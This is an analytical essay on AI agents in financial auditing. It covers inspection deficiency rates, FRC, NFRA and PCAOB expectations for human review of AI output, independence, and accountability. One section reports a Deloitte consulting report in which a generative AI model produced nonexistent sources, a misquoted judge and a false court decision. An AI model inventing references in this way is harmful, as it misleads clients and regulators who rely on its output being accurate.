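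Clare Walsh of the Institute of Analytics told Raconteur it was unclear whether firms could ever prove that a tool detects everything regulators expect. Auditors without AI don't meet that standard either.

### Inspection results as a baseline

Without measurements from the firms, regulators' inspection results are the closest thing to a baseline for human-led audits. In the United States, the PCAOB counts an audit as deficient under Part I.A of its reports when the firm did not obtain enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. It published the latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. These are the shares of inspected audits with such a deficiency, mostly from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025*.

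| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms generally do worse. The PCAOB reported an audit deficiency rate of 39% for 2024 across all the firms it inspected, almost double the rate for the four largest.

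British audit inspections are a closer comparison for Project Exponential. KPMG's *Audit quality* reports that 91% of its FTSE 350 audits inspected in 2024/25 needed no more than limited improvements. The FTSE 350 includes the FTSE 250, so an AI-run audit of a FTSE 250 company would be compared with a fairly good record.

The American results mostly describe audits from before the new agents. The PCAOB (2026) states in its report on Deloitte that the 2025 inspections covered financial years generally ending in 2024. Firms were already using some AI, however, and EY called its 5% rate a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The published rates don't separate audits that used AI from those that didn't, so they can't support or refute EY's explanation.

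Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits look risky, and they check only part of each one, so 8% also isn't the share of all audits that are deficient. A deficiency means the auditor lacked the evidence to know whether the accounts are materially misstated. It doesn't necessarily mean that they are, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that only one of the 312 audits led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The Center, which represents the audit profession, offers this as reassurance. It doesn't give the cause of the restatement, so we can't tell whether AI was involved. The count also leaves out any errors that the company, its auditor and the inspector all missed, because a restatement happens only after somebody discovers the error.

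There is also some doubt that audits improved as much as the figures suggest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of EY's one-year improvement arising by chance at 1 in 6,000. Claude did the calculation, and the author checked it. The counts are public (about 18 deficient audits out of 64, then three out of 64), and a standard comparison of two proportions gives about the same answer.

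The earlier trend would have given the four firms a combined rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%, but a change in the audits may not explain the difference. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The post suggests that the board or the Commission may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

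Results elsewhere have worsened. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* summarises a survey by the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators, which covers firms in the same six networks. Inspectors had at least one finding on 35% of audits in the 2025 survey, up from 26% in 2022. National regulators use their own standards for what counts as a finding, so the 35% and the 8% aren't directly comparable, but the opposite trends are a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the American decline.

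Agents might improve a firm's inspection results without catching more misstatements. Inspectors judge whether the evidence on file supports the opinion, and agents can produce a great deal of evidence. If they tested all 4,000 maintenance contracts under the wrong revenue rule, the file would contain far more evidence than one based on a sample of 60. An inspector who knew the rule and opened a contract would see the problem, but one who looked mainly at how much work the firm had done might be impressed.

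### Deloitte's report with invented references

In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after readers learned that some of the sources cited in the report did not exist. The work was consulting on a system for enforcing the conditions of welfare benefits, not an audit of financial statements, although the government's statement called it an "independent assurance review".

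The Deloitte report cited nonexistent studies and publications, misquoted a judge and referred to a false court decision, according to Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI*. A welfare law expert noticed the errors. Deloitte then published a corrected version disclosing that it had used a generative AI model for part of the work. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

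Accounting Today doesn't describe the reviews the report went through before publication, so we don't know whether a reviewer skipped the references or Deloitte never asked anyone to check them. The article cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees review all of its output before use.

Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to find, because a reviewer only has to look them up. If one reference in ten is false, a reviewer who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false reference. This check takes perhaps an hour and very little expertise. A misread maintenance clause takes more time and expertise to find, because the contract exists and the citation leads to the right page.

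The government's assurance that the recommendations still stood is only partly comforting. Recommendations can be right even when some of their sources do not exist, just as an audit opinion can be right when the auditor lacked the evidence for it. But missing evidence would be a serious failing in an audit, and the PCAOB would count it as a deficiency even if the accounts turned out to be correct.

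The welfare expert could find Deloitte's errors because the government had published the report and its references pointed to public sources. Audit workpapers are confidential, so if an AI agent cites a customer confirmation that doesn't exist, no outside expert will see the citation. The error will stay on file unless one of the firm's reviewers or an inspector tries to open the confirmation.

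## What regulators require of the human reviewer

Regulators in Britain, India and the United States hold the auditor responsible if an inspector finds that an audit file cites a customer confirmation that doesn't exist, even if an AI agent added the citation. Their rules set out what a human reviewer should achieve, but they aren't evidence that reviewers can achieve it.

The FRC's guidance of 27 March 2026 on generative and agentic AI is the most detailed. The FRC wrote it for the technical teams that build and test an audit firm's tools. It was the first of its kind from any audit regulator, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026).

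### What can go wrong

The FRC divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misuse of output and non-compliant methodology.

Output is deficient when it is wrong or incomplete. A language model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict itself, and errors can grow as one component passes them to the next. Users can also cause deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, a user prompts a tool to assess each of a company's controls separately and then combine the results. The user doesn't mention weaknesses the controls share, so the overall assessment may be too favourable. At the equipment maker, such a tool might approve the control over new sales and the control over refunds without detecting that both depend on the same manager.

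Misuse happens when the output is right but an auditor misunderstands it. For example, an auditor may treat a risk assessment tool's score as the conclusion when it should inform their judgement.

A non-compliant methodology is probably the hardest problem for a reviewer to notice. The tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions, but those instructions don't meet auditing standards. For example, an AI tool might read all 4,000 of the equipment maker's contracts, where an auditor would have tested 60. The FRC notes that output covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item. If the firm's manual lets auditors count each AI reading as an audit test, a reviewer can compare every workpaper with the manual and find nothing wrong.

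### How much depends on people

The FRC groups protections against deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Certification means evaluating and testing a tool for a particular use.

The FRC accepts less extensive human review if a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it. If staff write their own prompts, central testing is a less reliable guide to the results, so the review may need to be more thorough.

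One reason the FRC gives for controlling a tool more tightly is that review may not reliably identify deficient output. The FRC also treats people as a possible cause of errors. Someone who doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or has automation bias may let an agent continue when it should stop.

The FRC uses "review" to mean examining a tool's final output and "oversight" to mean examining or directing an agent's work at control points. Suppose an agent finds the December contracts, extracts their terms, recalculates the revenue and drafts a workpaper. A reviewer reads the draft. Someone overseeing the agent could compare its list of contracts with the sales register, then open a few contracts before it calculates anything. They could then notice that the extracted terms omit a condition about customer acceptance, which correct-looking calculations would later hide.

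Control points take time, however. If an audit includes 200 such tests with five control points each, and each decision takes two minutes, the decisions take more than 33 hours. Two minutes is also too short for a contract that takes five minutes to read. The FRC lets firms decide where to put control points. If a firm puts them everywhere, people may simply approve every request.

### Board minutes that an auditor still reads

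In one of the FRC's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses AI to summarise a company's board minutes, which auditors read for signs of risk. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, searches for themes across the whole period and combines the results. The model is prompted to cite a passage for every point and to include any matter of uncertain relevance.

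The auditor must read the minutes as well as the summary. If the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their risk assessment, they look more closely at the passages it cites. The firm suggests that the reviewer be someone who understands the company.

This reviewer has a good chance of catching the omissions, distortions and inventions the firm is worried about. If the summary left out the directors' discussion of a wave of returned machines, the reviewer could still find it in the minutes. The reviewer can't catch anything the directors kept out of the minutes, but neither could an auditor working without AI.

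The value of the review depends largely on how carefully the auditor reads the minutes. The summary is meant to direct the auditor to the most relevant passages, so the auditor will probably read the others faster. The FRC doesn't specify whether to read the summary or the minutes first. Reading the minutes first and noting the main risks would take little extra time and give the auditor an independent view to compare with the summary.

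The firm also accepts more errors from the tool in testing because it expects a person to read the minutes. An auditor who doesn't read them is therefore relying on a tool that the firm might not have approved unless someone read the minutes too.

### Contracts that possibly nobody reads

The FRC's other worked example is the tool that scores revenue contracts and selects the risky ones for testing. By default, nobody reviews the classification of each contract. The firm relies mostly on decisions and tests it made beforehand:

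- Accounting specialists help choose the signals of risk and decide how much each one counts.
- The certification team tests the tool on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology.
- The team includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts, to see whether the model passes them to a person.
- The firm sets the score above which auditors will test a contract. A lower threshold means more contracts to test and fewer risky ones missed.

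The FRC reasons that because nobody reviews the tool's individual classifications on real audits, test results are a good guide to how it will perform there. That is true only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. The hypothetical firm's criteria for when teams may use the tool should help, but an otherwise ordinary set of contracts can contain an unusual clause.

The model also has to detect its own uncertainty before it can flag a case for review, which the older models in Berger and colleagues' tests failed to do. Newer models may do better, but a firm should test them on its own contracts.

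| | Board minutes | Contract selection |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | A summary with citations | A risk score for each contract |
| What the auditor must read | All the minutes | Contracts above the threshold |
| When a person gets involved | Every time | When the model asks, when reviewing the overall result, and when testing selected contracts |
| Main source of confidence | The auditor's reading, with testing as support | Testing before release |
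| Errors the auditor can catch | Omissions, distortions and inventions | Sound contracts with high scores; results that don't fit the company |
| Errors the auditor will probably miss | Matters missing from the minutes | A risky contract with a low score |

An auditor testing the selected contracts can sometimes discover that the tool is misreading a clause. Suppose the tool misreads a maintenance clause in 40 contracts, but four of them also contain a refund clause that puts them above the threshold. An auditor who tests those four could notice the misreading and ask for the other 36. If none of the 40 has another risky feature, the auditor never sees the clause.

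The audit file records which contracts the tool selected, which signals they showed and what testing the auditor did. The firm keeps the rest of the tool's documentation centrally. This saves copying it into every file, but the partner who signs the opinion may not know which clauses the tool handled badly during certification. A one-page summary of those results would help the partner decide where to look.

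### Why less certain output can be acceptable

The FRC allows this arrangement because an audit is meant to reduce overall audit risk. A firm may accept a higher chance that a procedure's output is wrong if the procedure would reduce that risk much more than the alternatives when its output is right. The expected audit risk must still be lower than with the alternatives.

In this invented example, 40 of the equipment maker's 4,000 contracts are misstated because of the same clause. An auditor has time to test 60 contracts and will recognise the misstatement in any affected contract they open. If the tool reads the clause correctly, it gives at least some of the 40 its highest scores; if not, it gives them all low scores. The table shows the chance that the auditor opens at least one misstated contract.

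| How the auditor chooses 60 contracts | Tool reads the clause correctly | Tool misreads the clause |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 46% | 46% |
| All by highest score | 100% | 0% |
| 30 by highest score, 30 at random | 100% | 26% |

Choosing all 60 contracts by score is better than choosing them at random unless the tool has more than about a 54% chance of misreading the clause. A firm is unlikely to certify a tool that unreliable, so the FRC's argument is sound. But one misreading can keep every affected contract out of the sample, and the same tool may repeat it on hundreds of audits.

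Choosing half the sample at random gives the auditor some chance of noticing if the tool works poorly, but the auditor will probably find fewer misstatements when it works well. The FRC's example allows random selection, since the firm may also use other procedures to test revenue.

### Duties in India, the United States and elsewhere

In August 2026, India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) published a note on technology in audits. Financial Express reports that the regulator called auditors' responsibility "non-delegable" and told them not to blame technology for a wrong conclusion. NFRA also warned that relying too heavily on machine output may itself be a failure of competence, judgement and due care. On that view, an auditor could be at fault for accepting an AI-drafted workpaper without challenge, even if its conclusion was correct.

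It may be hard to prove that an auditor relied on AI too much. An auditor who accepts 98% of an agent's workpapers may be careless or may have a very good agent, and the acceptance rate alone can't show which. A record of which source documents the auditor opened would help.

NFRA also told firms to evaluate tools themselves instead of relying on vendors' accuracy claims. It wants riskier tools to get more scrutiny, so an agent that selects and tests samples needs more than a translation tool does.

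The PCAOB has no standard specifically for generative AI. Fieldguide, which sells AI software to auditors, explains that American auditors have to follow the existing standards whether or not they use generative AI. They must know what data a tool used and evaluate whether its output is relevant and reliable. If the data came from the client, they also need evidence that it is complete and accurate. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file what work was done and how the evidence supports the conclusion.

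Another PCAOB standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 and covers quality control across a firm, including whether its technology is reliable enough. The PCAOB is also cutting the deadline for assembling the final audit file from 45 days after the report's release to 14. This should discourage teams from checking AI output only after the opinion is issued, when the findings can no longer influence it.

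Fieldguide warns that an inspector can't tell an undocumented check from one that never happened. But a note doesn't prove that the reviewer did the check. A reviewer can write "agreed to contract" in a few seconds, and the note looks the same whether they read the contract or only the AI system's quotation from it.

The FRC's auditing standard on quality within an audit, which includes duties on supervision and a warning about automation bias, is the British version of an international standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors in many other countries therefore have similar duties when they review AI output. The standard makes the engagement partner responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work, but it doesn't specify how many contracts the partner should open when an AI agent has tested all of them.

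Inspectors have had little chance to see how well these duties work with AI. DataSnipper, another audit software company, says this is the case in Britain because inspections follow a one-year delay and firms at first used generative AI mostly for general productivity. It reports that the FRC planned to review the eight largest firms' use of generative AI later in 2026. UKTN's *Audit regulator publishes first ever guidance on AI use* (2025) reports that in 2025 the FRC found "no formal monitoring performed" of AI's effect on audit quality at the six largest firms.

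### When the auditor's AI has advice for the company

An AI agent that reads 4,000 contracts may find something useful to the company's managers, such as which salespeople grant the most generous refunds. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes guidance on sharing such findings, which the FRC published on 16 November 2026. The guidance adds no requirements but explains how existing ones apply.

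The FRC describes four threats to an auditor's independence:

- **Management:** the auditor effectively helps to run the company.
- **Self-review:** the auditor later has to judge the results of their own work.
- **Self-interest:** sharing an insight may look like a demonstration of the firm's technology to win more business.
- **Familiarity:** regular advice on matters unrelated to the audit may make the auditor seem too close to management.

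Umesh (2026) explains in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit. Auditors can still report significant findings and control weaknesses when auditing standards require it. The FRC doesn't expect them to document a formal assessment for every insight.

The guidance also covers auditors who give a company access to their technology. Suppose the equipment maker uses its auditor's tool to find maintenance clauses and corrects its books to match the results. If the auditor then tests the books with the same tool, the human reviewer would see 4,000 contracts with no exceptions, because the books would already match the tool's results, including any mistakes.

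A company and its auditor can end up relying on the same language model without any improper relationship, by separately buying products built on it. Independence rules concern the auditor's interests and relationships, so complying with them doesn't make the errors of the two AI systems independent.

### What executives need before they sign

Under Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives of listed companies certify that, to their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. In *When AI Writes the Number*, Sampath (2026) argues that executives need a reasonable basis for certifying this. People who prepared the figures could each explain their part, but an AI can't be held to account for its reasoning in the same way, so the basis has to come from how the company tests and controls the AI. This is a consultant's interpretation of the certification,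 but a sensible one.

At one company, an automated control confirmed that every payment followed the approval rules but did not check the underlying data, which was wrong. The company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. An executive who relied on the control would have had little basis for certifying the resulting figures.

Sampath also warns finance teams against leaving AI controls to the IT department. IT staff can run the system, but accountants should decide how much variance is acceptable or how closely someone should review a large payment. He wants companies to map every automated decision and specify what the reviewer must see, record and keep before they set up a tool.

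The equipment maker's finance chief could ask which rule the AI preparer applies to maintenance contracts and which accountant approved it. They could also have an accountant rework a random sample of contracts without seeing the AI's entries, then compare the results with the AI's. They could request a list of entries posted after a failed reconciliation and a record of any changes to the model or its spending limit during the year. The finance chief could understand this information without knowing how a language model works.

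In Britain, the FRC similarly expects companies to maintain effective oversight and control where they use AI in reporting, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026).

From 2026, boards that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code must also declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements* explains that each board decides which controls are material. The auditor considers whether the declaration conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned in the audit, but gives no opinion on whether the controls work. A board could therefore call its review of AI-written entries effective because someone approved every entry, and an investor might wrongly assume that the auditor tested this claim.

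### When jurors learn that AI did the work

Auditors may also have to defend their use of AI in court. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity on Auditor Liability*, a paper presented at a 2022 accounting conference, reports an experiment in which jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and the paper attributes it to how trustworthy jurors thought the audit approach was.

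The summary of the experiment gives no figures, so the effect could be small. Jurors may also have become more used to AI since 2022. But if the result holds, a firm has a reason to keep people involved in difficult work, where a reviewer's knowledge is most useful.

The experiment varied who performed the procedure and how complex it was, so it doesn't establish whether jurors would be more lenient towards an auditor who had reviewed the AI's work carefully. If jurors would not be more lenient, the fear of a lawsuit might lead firms to avoid AI, or to keep quiet about using it, instead of reviewing its work better.

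### Responsibility without the means to check

Regulators rely heavily on holding people responsible. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, says "our role is not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for them. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* likewise describes accountability as constant while the technology changes. British accountancy bodies issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI in June 2026.

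There is a good case for holding a person responsible. A partner who could be fined has a reason to read the contracts, ask for more staff or refuse to sign. If a firm could blame its software supplier, it would have less reason to support any of these. This approach also works for tools that don't exist yet, whereas detailed rules about particular models would soon be out of date.

Mark Babington, the FRC's head of regulatory standards, says auditors must be able to explain how they used AI, challenge its output and stand behind the evidence, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. A severe penalty gives a partner a reason to check that output, but the partner can't challenge an AI's score for a contract that nobody opened.

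Two experiments described earlier suggest that motivation helps most when people already know how to find the errors. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct judgements but were still misled. In Carrasco's experiment, a manager's presence seemed to help only the students who had practised preparing workpapers. The rewards and pressure in these experiments were mild compared with professional liability.

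The reviewer's time is also limited. The threat of a fine might make a reviewer want more hours to look for shared errors, but only someone who controls the budget can provide them.

Responsibility should extend to the people who decide how the reviewer works. The partner signs the opinion, but a central team chooses the contract tool's threshold, and other managers may set the staffing budget. QC 1000 places some of the responsibility on the firm, as does NFRA's demand that firms evaluate their own tools.

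Regulators could also ask firms to test their reviewers. The FRC describes in detail how to test an AI tool, including with edge cases and known weaknesses, but describes no comparable test for the people who review its output. A firm could plant errors in old workpapers and see how many its reviewers find in the time they normally have. If they found only three out of ten, the firm would have grounds to change the tool, the training or the hours allowed for review before a partner has to sign.
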